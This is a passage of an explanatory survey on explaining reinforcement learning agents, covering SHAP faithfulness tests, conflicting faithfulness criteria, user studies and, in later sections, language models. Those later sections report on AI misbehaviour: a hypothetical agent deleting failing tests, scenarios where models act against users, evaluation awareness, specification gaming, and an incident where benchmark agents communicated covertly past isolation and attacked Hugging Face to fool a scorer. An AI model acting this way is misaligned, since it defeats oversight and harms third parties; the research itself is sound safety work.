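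The result also depends on how the researchers hide the pixels. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so blacking out a region removes its objects, while random pixels add clutter. The researchers used both, because earlier work on image classifiers had shown that this choice strongly affects the result. They also tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the saliency methods and chose among them by scores on this same metric. This avoids marking a method down for bad settings, but it favours maps that suit the metric.

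### Hiding the inputs that rank highest

The standard test of faithfulness removes or alters the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much performance drops. If the ranking is faithful, removing these features should do the most damage. For an agent, the performance measure can be the return over whole episodes. Insertion is a variant of this test.

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this test to agents that control several continuous actions at once, such as the torques on a robot's joints. SHAP gives each feature a separate value for every action. To get one importance per feature, they calculated

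FIⱼ = (1/A) · Σ [ mean|φⱼₐ| / σₐ ], summed over the A actions

Here mean|φⱼₐ| is the average size of feature j's SHAP values for action a, and σₐ is that action's standard deviation. Dividing by σₐ prevents an action with a wide range from dominating the average. If a feature's SHAP values have an average size of 0.2 for an action with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.1 for one with a standard deviation of 1, the feature's importance is (0.2/0.5 + 0.1/1)/2 = 0.25.

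They then blinded each agent to one feature at a time, by fixing that feature at its average value, and ran it for 100 episodes. If SHAP identifies the features that matter for performance, the most important ones should leave the lowest returns, and the correlation should be close to −1:

| Environment | Features | Actions | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|---|
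| Swimmer (a jointed robot in water) | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| LunarLander with continuous engines | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

In HalfCheetah, importance accounts for only 28% of the variation in the remaining return, and hiding some low-importance features did more damage than hiding high-importance ones. In Hopper, hiding any feature caused almost the same collapse.

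The researchers watched the episodes in which hiding a low-ranked feature had ruined the return, and in all of them the robot had fallen over or left the range of positions that the environment allows. A feature may change the torques very little on average and still be needed to keep the robot upright.

The SHAP values explain the agent's actions, while the test measures its return. In the terms of Beechey and colleagues, the test checks an explanation of behaviour against an outcome. So a weak correlation does not show that the SHAP values explain the actions incorrectly. Engelhardt and colleagues mention Shapley values based on the return as an alternative but leave them to future work because they take more computation.

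Blinding a finished agent shows which features that agent relies on, but not whether the task requires them. Most new Hopper agents trained without one of the features reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with all features. The original agent collapsed without features that another agent could manage without. A developer who is deciding which sensors to install therefore needs to train new agents without the features in question.

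Average returns can hide what went wrong. When the researchers hid the angle of Swimmer's front segment, the agent did either very well or very badly. It could still observe how fast the segment was turning, but this speed is zero at both ends of the swing. The agent therefore had to guess which side the segment was on, and it stopped moving if it guessed wrong.

Engelhardt and colleagues also measured the sampling error in SHAP values by comparing results from fewer background states with results from 1,000. For LunarLander, their fitted curves give an error of about 0.05 standard deviations of the action with 100 randomly drawn states, and about 0.01 with 100 cluster centres. They considered five background states enough in all six environments. But this shows only that the estimates are stable. If SHAP's marginal averages include the policy's outputs for impossible combinations of features,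 a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same flawed quantity.

Charts of SHAP values over time can be misleading. In Swimmer, one velocity's contribution to a joint's torque switched suddenly from strongly positive to strongly negative. The torque itself had jumped at the same moment, so the switch does not show that the feature's role had reversed. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the action and its average, so when the action changes sign, the SHAP value of a feature that contributes most of it usually changes sign too.

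Suppose the average torque is 0 and the torque jumps from +1 to −1, while the velocity's contribution goes from +0.8 to −0.8. The velocity accounts for 80% of the action both before and after, so the change of sign does not show that the agent relies on velocity any more or less. Similarly, a change from red to blue in the coloured curves of Liessner and colleagues may reflect only that the car has stopped accelerating and started braking.

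### Criteria that rank the same explanations differently

Some failures of a removal test come from the test. Suppose an agent decides whether to brake for a person in the road. It observes its speed and has two sensors that can detect the person, a camera and a radar. With some inputs hidden, the probability of braking is:

| Inputs available | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Speed only | 0.1 |
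| Camera, radar or both, without speed | 0.6 |
| Speed and at least one of the sensors | 0.9 |

One explanation attributes the agent's braking to the camera, and another attributes it to the speed. Comprehensiveness, a criterion from natural language processing, measures how far the output falls when the identified feature is removed. Removing the speed lowers the probability of braking by 0.3, but removing the camera does not lower it, because the agent uses the radar instead. By this criterion, the speed is the better explanation.

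Sufficiency also measures the fall in probability, but it keeps only the named feature, and a smaller fall is better. The probability falls by 0.3 with only the camera and by 0.8 with only the speed, so the camera is the better explanation by this criterion.

Both results are correct, because the camera is nearly enough on its own but the agent could also do without it. The exact Shapley values are 0.33 for the camera, 0.33 for the radar and 0.23 for the speed. A test that hides one feature at a time would reject this ranking even though it was calculated correctly. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that interactions between features explain some of the mismatches in their own results.

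Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe every such criterion by three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the criterion runs the model, such as the input without the camera.
- The assessment determines which response counts in favour of the explanation, such as a large fall in the output.
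- The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one score, usually by averaging them, but sometimes by calculating a correlation.

They rewrote eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. One of these, infidelity, is computed by altering the input, using the attributions to predict how the output will change, and averaging the squared errors. For a model with four features, they constructed three explanations such that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different one best.

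Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement arises because the criteria measure different quantities, not because some of them measure a single quantity poorly. The quantities differ because an explanation such as "the camera" can mean either that the agent would not have braked without the camera or that the camera was enough to make it brake. Which claim matters depends only on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who wants to stop needless braking probably wants the input whose removal would stop it. An operator who wants to predict braking from a few conditions has more use for an input that is enough on its own.

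One case study is the letter in which a US bank gives its main reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy borrowing, so a letter with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy borrowing would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

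The analysis covers prediction models, and it applies to an agent's policy only one decision at a time. It excludes tests that retrain the model, such as the Hopper experiment, and does not cover effects that build up over an episode. Researchers can still choose a criterion that favours their own method, so they should state and justify their choice before they compute any scores.

### Checking explanations that a language model wrote

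Language models can now run explanation tools and turn the results into prose, which makes plausible explanations very easy to produce. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such explanations are also faithful. It uses Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters.

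The benchmark has 41 questions about three policies trained with different rewards. One reward favours finding diamonds, one favours collecting many items, and one penalises attacking monsters. One of the questions is why a policy makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. An answer based only on general knowledge of the game would be sensible but the same for all three policies, so it may be false for any of them.

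Their own method, FAX, drafts an explanation with the help of SHAP, counterfactuals, a HIGHLIGHTS summary and a tool that edits the game state. It then checks the draft:

1. Split the draft into separate claims, such as "it made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron".
2. Pick out the claims that rest only on SHAP, on the summary or on the language model's own assumptions.
3. For each of these, run the policy on edited states or search for a counterfactual, with at most three calls per claim. If the claim about iron is right, removing the iron from the state should change the action.
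4. Keep the claims that pass, remove or rewrite those that fail, and leave out or qualify the rest.

To score an explanation, the language model that FAX runs on writes five predictions that follow from it. Each prediction pairs a change to the state with the action the policy should then take. The program makes each change and runs the policy, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. The language model also rates how informative and fluent each explanation is.

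| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Raw tool outputs, no language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Draft from FAX, without checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

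The unchecked drafts read as well as the checked explanations, but their predictions were right much less often. Asking the model to reconsider its draft (reflection) did not help. When Kim and colleagues compared the versions on identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection and did better on 34 of the 41 questions. With a smaller language model as the judge, FAX scored 0.28 and the next best method scored 0.17.

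The figure of 0.46 is the share of correct predictions, not the share of true statements in an explanation, and each explanation is tested on different predictions. An explanation that describes a few simple reactions may be easier to predict from than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX also checks its claims by editing states, which is how the benchmark tests them, so the language model may be able to base a prediction on an edit that FAX has already tried. In a separate test on tabular data, the researchers gave copied edits less weight, but they describe no such correction for Crafter. They did not try giving another method the same number of extra runs of the policy, and the evaluation had no human participants. FAX uses about 38,700 tokens per question with the checking and 14,900 without it.

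The tabular test shows how a plausible explanation can pass a test of faithfulness. The models to be explained predicted diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, and guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, the highest of all the methods, and FAX scored 0.70. The language model had no access to the models it was explaining, but it could roughly predict what such models tend to do.

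The researchers then retrained each model without its most important feature, such as glucose for diabetes. The score of the language model without tools fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. A benchmark can therefore separate the two qualities only if it includes models that behave in ways an informed person would not expect.

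## Do explanations help people to spot a faulty agent?

A faithful explanation is of little use if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers test what people conclude through user studies, in which they show participants an explanation and then ask them questions about the agent. The results depend heavily on the questions.

### What user studies measure

Suppose the participants are studying the driving agent that brakes near any sign, whatever limit it shows.

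- Predicting the next action. Participants see a state and say what the agent will do. On roads where every sign lowers the limit, someone who wrongly believes that the agent reads the limits will still predict every action correctly. The test therefore has to include a sign that raises the limit.
- Choosing the better agent. Participants see two agents and say which performs better. They have to notice a difference but need not understand it, and guessing is right half the time.
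- Finding a fault. Participants say whether an agent is faulty, or what triggers the fault. The test has to include sound agents, because a person who calls every agent faulty never misses one. If 10 of 100 agents are faulty, and a participant suspects 8 of these and 18 of the sound ones, fewer than a third of the suspicions are right.
- Calibrated trust. This is trust that matches what the agent can do. A passenger with calibrated trust relies on the car before a lower limit and takes over before a higher one.
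- Satisfaction. Participants rate how clear, detailed or useful the explanation was, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the others. A passenger might be satisfied with the plausible but unfaithful explanation from the previous section, but would still be unprepared for the first sign that raises the speed limit.

In tests, saliency maps have done little to help people predict what a model will do. In two studies of image classifiers, people who saw the maps predicted the output better than people who did not, but were still right only about 60% of the time. Two studies of reinforcement learning agents found no clear advantage from the maps.

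### Well-chosen moments, heat maps or both

These figures come from a review in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), which also reports a larger test by the same researchers. The researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game points. Another earned rewards only for eating power pills, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while. The third earned the normal points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

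The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into four groups. For each agent, every participant watched a video made of five short clips. Two groups saw random moments of play, and the other two saw important and varied moments chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. In each pair, one group also saw a green heat map over the clips.

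In one task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. In the other task, they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the agent that scored more. Huber and colleagues used this choice to measure calibrated trust.

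| What the group saw | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction after picking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The choice of moments made the biggest difference. Without heat maps, showing important moments instead of random ones improved both the object score (p = 0.008) and the choice of agent (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of moments had no effect. People who saw random moments did little better than guessing when they compared agents.

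Heat maps brought no significant improvement in either task. The closest result was a rise from 54% to 65% when they were added to random moments (p = 0.062). On the object task, adding maps to random moments halved the score. The researchers tested only for improvement (p = 0.965), but a test for a decline would give a p-value of about 0.035, so the maps may well have misled people. Satisfaction hardly changed, so measuring satisfaction alone would have missed the drop.

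Participants rarely used the maps, and mentioned them in fewer than one in three of their justifications in the object task. In pilot studies, a few people also misread maps that lit up many areas. The agent had not yet learned which areas mattered, but these people thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. The 19 participants with training in AI chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

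The maps did seem to help people describe the agents' strategies in writing. Among people who saw important moments, the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 with maps (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Anderson and colleagues found a similarly uncertain benefit from maps (p = 0.086), and a clearer one from reward decomposition.

The scoring may have underrated the heat maps. Huber and colleagues chose the correct objects largely from the rewards, because nobody knows exactly what a network uses. An agent rewarded for power pills may rely on something else, as the Pong agents did when they followed the opponent's paddle. Participants would then lose points for naming an object that a faithful heat map highlighted.

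### Guessing an agent's goal

A heat map also does not show what the agent expects to happen later. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, proposes splitting the Q-value by time:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γ·E[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹·E[r_N−1] + (everything after that)

In one example, an agent can take two paths and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The upper path gives no reward for four steps and then a reward of 4, which is worth 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26 after discounting. The lower path gives no reward on the first step and then 1 on each of the next four, which is worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52. The totals show that the lower path is better, but not that its rewards come sooner and in smaller amounts.

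Towers changed the agent's network to output a list of expected rewards for each action instead of one total. Retraining started from an already trained agent, and the new versions scored nearly as well as the original in three Atari games. The language model GPT-4o then turned the list into a sentence for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning, for example that the agent would probably eat a dot in two steps and another in five.

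Towers tested these sentences on 100 people, using four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating power pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to get caught quickly. Participants saw a single game frame with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

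Participants saw four kinds of explanation: the sentences, clips of similar moments from a record of past play, a plain statement of the agent's next action, and a heat map from SARFA. They gave 400 answers for each kind.

| Explanation | Right answers | Right answers for the agent that wanted to be caught | Rating for "helped me understand" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar moments | 53.0% | 44.1% | 3.56 |
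| Sentence about expected rewards | 34.9% | 50.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 26% | 3.50 |
| SARFA heat map | 22.5% | 16% | 3.23 |

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurate their answers were. They rated the next action almost as highly as the clips, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. They gave the lowest rating to the sentences, which had the second-best results. When shown the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. Across all the explanations, the correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was only 0.16.

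The agent that tried to get caught is the closest this study has to a faulty agent, and the sentences were the best way to recognise it. But it was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, people given the sentences did barely better than guessing. A real fault would rarely be so easy to see. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned from a positive reward. The heat maps were misleading, since in 37 of the 100 answers about the agent that tried to get caught, people mistook it for the one that eats dots.

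The clips had an advantage in this task because they show the behaviour itself. Someone who watches Pac-Man chase ghosts does not need to work out the goal from a description. Towers also suspects that some participants guessed, since most spent only three to six minutes on all 16 questions. Prior experience with AI did not help. People who had it answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2% for people without it. This is a reason to doubt the hint from Huber and colleagues' 19 trained participants, although the two studies defined experience differently.

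### Counterfactual images and "even if" explanations

In 2021, Olson and colleagues tested their drawn counterfactual frames, mentioned in the second section, on people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants were better at identifying an agent that the researchers had deliberately made faulty when they saw the drawn frames than when they saw no explanation or the most similar real frames in which the agent acted differently. The comparison with no explanation is valuable because an explanation can make people's answers worse, as the poor maps did for the chess players in the study by Puri and colleagues.

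RACCER, described in the second section, looks for counterfactuals that the agent could reach. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), a thesis at Trinity College Dublin, compared it with a generative method in a small grid game. Participants first saw states from the game, along with changed versions of each state in which the agent would have chosen another action, such as chopping or shooting. They then answered questions about the agent's behaviour, compared agents with different preferences and rated the explanations. RACCER's counterfactuals helped them understand the agent better than the generative ones did.

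The participants saw explanations from the tree-search version of RACCER, which was by far the slowest in the bike-sharing test and so the least practical for an operator who needs an answer immediately.

Gajcin also developed semifactual explanations, which describe a very different state in which the outcome would be the same. In the throttle example, a semifactual would be "even if the car had made up 60% of its speed shortfall, the throttle would still be fully open". In a farming example from the thesis, more rain would not have made the fruit any heavier. Semifactuals show how firm a decision is, as do the robustness regions of STACHE.

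In a separate user study, people rated these semifactuals highly, but the explanations did not significantly improve their understanding of the agent or change how they saw it, compared with semifactuals from a method built for classifiers. The study did not compare either kind with giving no explanation, so it is unclear whether both helped equally or neither helped.

### Letting people search for behaviour

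All these explanations show people what a researcher or an algorithm selected. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let users search a library of recorded behaviour instead. In the version for a simulated motorway, a user picks from menus the lane in which a clip should start and end, the car's position relative to other cars, and a condition that must hold or change along the way. The program translates the choices into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. For the game Frogger, "the frog crosses the river without turning back" becomes

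before river → (not down) U above river

where U means "until". The program then finds matching clips by reading through the recording at most twice.

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether 40 non-experts could use the menus. The participants matched clips, descriptions and queries, and answered four of the six questions correctly about 90% of the time. This shows that they understood the interface, but not that it taught them anything about the agent.

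In the second study, 13 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in AI or machine learning, investigated a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash into other cars. The students watched two videos of this, learned what the fault was, and proposed what triggered it. Then eight of them checked their ideas with queries, while five could only step through 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly right one 1, and the exact trigger 3. First guesses that included the exact trigger among others scored 2.

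| | Queries (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS clips (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students who named the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

If the tools were equally good, a result at least this favourable to queries would occur by chance about 32% of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the change, because the final answer had to be a single guess and so nobody could score 2 again. Three of the five students with clips had started on 2, and two of them dropped to 1.

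The students' reasoning gives better evidence than the scores. One student first believed that the car was speeding up to catch others, but found the exact trigger after nine queries and 72 clips. Students with fixed clips complained that they could not look for a case that would prove them wrong. Queries have an advantage here because someone who suspects that the second lane alone is the trigger can ask for clips in that lane with no car below.

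The test suited the tool, however, because the trigger consisted of exactly the features that the menus offered, and the students already knew what the fault was. If the trigger had been the speed of the car behind, no query in this version could have described it. A search also returns only recordings of what the agent has already done. The experimenter had to explain this to one student, who expected the program to make the agent attempt whatever the query described.

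### Planted faults and real ones

None of these studies gave engineers an agent with a fault that nobody had planted. The 13 students are the closest substitute. Researchers have used explanations to find real faults, such as the Pinball agent nudging the table and the submarine running out of oxygen. But those researchers had invented or adapted the methods and had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether other engineers would have found the faults as quickly by watching replays.

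The planted faults also favoured explanations that show behaviour, because the Pac-Man agents with different rewards played differently and the motorway car visibly lost control. An agent that relies on a misleading input may look normal in every recording. When Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on hint pixels, they could not distinguish these agents from the control group by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly. Heat maps are most likely to help with such agents, which the studies of Huber and colleagues and Towers did not test. Their results show that clips work better than maps for agents with visibly different goals, but not that maps are useless for finding hidden shortcuts.

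A fairer test would give developers a mixture of sound agents and agents with natural faults. Half of the developers would use an explanation tool, and the others would have only the simulator and the logs. Such a test would need many people. If 50% of developers found a fault without the tool and 70% found it with the tool, researchers would need about 93 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold.

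## Do these methods work for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

The language models behind AI assistants also learn partly by trial and error. Developers first train a model to predict text, then give it tasks and reward it for results such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. The model can then work as an agent that writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command. On a long task, it may do this thousands of times.

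A language model's state is all the text it has read and written so far. This text may fill hundreds of pages, grows with every step and almost never occurs twice, whereas the car in the first section observed only four numbers. But unlike the game and driving agents, a language model can write down reasons for its actions, and many models do so before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. Agents that work in groups may also send each other messages.

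### Which methods carry over

The length of the text is a problem for some of the earlier methods but not for others:

| Method | Use on a language model |
|---|---|
| Perturbation and counterfactuals | Carry over. The tester deletes or rewrites part of the text and runs the model again. |
| Gradients | Work for anyone who has the weights, but they score fragments of words, which mean about as little on their own as single pixels. |
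| Shapley values | Exact values are out of reach, since 40 sentences have about 1.1 trillion subsets. Sampling is possible for single decisions. |
| Sweeps over designed scenarios | Carry over, because a tester can write new scenarios as text. |
| Decision trees and policy graphs | Fail unless someone first reduces the text to a short list of features. |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Needs a new measure of importance, because language models usually have no Q-values. |
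| Replaying the training log | Fails on scale, as it does for other neural networks. |
| Random testing | Carries over, provided that the model behaves the same way under test as in use. |

### Editing the context

Suppose an agent has to repair a program and instead deletes a failing test. Its instructions contain the sentence "All tests must pass by tonight". To find out whether this sentence mattered, a tester returns to the moment before the deletion, removes the sentence and lets the model choose again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the tester runs both versions many times. If the agent deletes the test in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 4 of 20 without it, the sentence's score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

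The tester can rerun either one step or the whole task. Checking 40 sentences with 20 runs each, plus 20 runs of the original, takes 820 runs. That is 820 steps if the tester reruns only one step, or 1.64 million if the tester reruns all of a 2,000-step task. Rerunning one step helps explain a single action, and rerunning the whole task also covers that action's consequences.

The weaknesses of perturbation also apply to language models. If the user also wrote "don't stop until everything is green", deleting either sentence alone may change nothing, as with the car's camera and radar. A deletion can also leave a text that no user would write.

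Asking the model why it acted would take much less effort, but its answer may be plausible without reflecting the real reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. When the prompt told them to pick out the important words first, their edits became smaller and looked more like a person's, but were less faithful to the model's behaviour.

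### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

A developer can also train a model to give faithful reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment that does this with reinforcement learning. The method adds something to a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" to the question changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the word influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

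The reward for each explanation is

r = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

Here I is 1 if the addition changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the addition. The model earns the reward by mentioning an addition that changed the answer or leaving out one that did not. The addition changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time.

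The researchers measured success by the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. Suppose 50 of 100 additions changed the answer, and the model mentioned 40 of these and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/2,500 = 0.6.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on two datasets of everyday reasoning questions. Some models learned from random words inserted into the question. Others learned from hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers then tested each model on unseen questions from the same datasets and on two new datasets:

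| Addition | Model | Same datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Hint | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The paper concludes that the skill carries over to new datasets, but its figures support this only for hints. This may be because hints are easier to judge. A model that has just given the wrong answer its user suggested can guess that the hint was responsible without knowing how it works itself, but a random word gives it no similar clue.

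There was little sign of transfer between the two kinds of addition. The text reports a correlation of 0.178 for the Llama model trained on random words and tested on hints, but the results table gives 0.057 for that direction and 0.178 for the reverse.

The program that detected mentions may also have inflated the gains. In one example, Qwen changed its answer from "yes" to "maybe" after the researchers inserted "smilingly". The untrained model's explanation referred to "the idea of smiling", but the program did not count this as a mention. A trained version used the exact word and earned the reward. Some of the improvement may come from repeating the added word, although the researchers found no overall increase in copying from the question.

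Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the model to answer yes or no when asked whether the addition had changed its decision. The model learned to do this on familiar data, but when asked to explain its decision, it still tended to give generic reasons rather than disclose the addition's influence.

The influence labels came from the models before training. Training may have changed their answers, so a label could describe a decision the model would no longer make. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines this problem by training a model to say how its answer would change without a cue, then checking whether the explanations better fit the original model or the trained one. It reports that the explanations can follow the model's changed behaviour even though the training labels stay fixed.

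Planted words are also simpler than the influences on an agent in real use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore trains models to predict the effects of prompt edits that researchers have already tested. The trained models were also much better than the original model at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer.

### Varying the scenario

A sweep for a language model varies the facts of the story the model is given. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, the model filters email and can mark a security alert about AI as spam. The researchers varied 12 factors independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether anyone would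 review its actions. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models, and other language models judged whether each response contained the unwanted behaviour.

They then fitted the formula

P(unwanted action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

where b sets the starting rate and each c is the effect of one factor. The formula works with odds. If the starting rate is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. A factor that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 19, a rate of 9.5%, and two such factors together make them 4 to 19, or 17.4%.

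The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with people's goals, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but individual models varied a lot.

The formula adds the factors' effects, so it can miss factors that work only in combination. In the window example of the fourth section, each temperature matters only together with the other, so the formula would give both an effect of zero. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to modify their scenarios because the first versions produced almost no unwanted behaviour. If researchers adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because they selected a version in which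 misbehaviour happened to be common. The team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

The results of such tests apply to normal use only if the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

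Suppose a model deletes failing tests in 2% of jobs, but never when it recognises an evaluation. If it recognises 2% of evaluations, testers will measure a rate of 1.96%. If recognition rises to 20.6%, the measured rate will fall to 1.59%, and the model will seem to have improved although its behaviour in use is the same. At 90%, testers will measure 0.2%. More test runs would not correct this error. If the model recognised every evaluation, "this is a test" would be an input present in all testing and absent in use, so the results could not show what the model does without it.

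A model can also be aware that it is being evaluated without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 pairs of short prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the two versions and used the resulting direction as a probe. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7.

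The models rarely say that they think they are being tested. A language model judge found no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark. The probe's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated with whether the answer mentioned a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. However, when the researchers shifted the activations of four of the models towards the evaluation side, those models generally mentioned tests more often.

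Heidari and colleagues also compared successive training stages of the Olmo models. In the larger model, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 6.1%, mostly after training on example answers and after the final reasoning-oriented stage. The internal distinction already existed in the model trained only to predict text. The probe may partly reflect subject and style, which also differ between the benchmark questions and ordinary conversations.

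The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on open models' answers. The paper also describes a model trained to produce a marker when it infers that it is being tested, without mentioning this inference in its written reasoning. Like the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues, such a model can be used to test detection methods, because researchers know what a method should find.

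### Cheating the test

Reward hacking, such as a coding agent fooling the tests to earn its reward, is a common form of unwanted behaviour in language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies how often models exploit flaws in how their work is scored. To isolate the effect of training, it compares four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It also varies how much finished models reason before they act. Models that reasoned more exploited flaws slightly more often, but the size of the effect differed substantially between models. The models very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation, though the paper warns that they may sometimes be aware of it without revealing it.

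The largest body of evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

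About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated by creating folders with long names in a shared software store. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the permitted weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the computed flag. Instead, they looked for ways to deceive this imagined scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

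METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' reasoning supports this, as does the fact that they could already compute the flags before the attack. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those assigned such programs.

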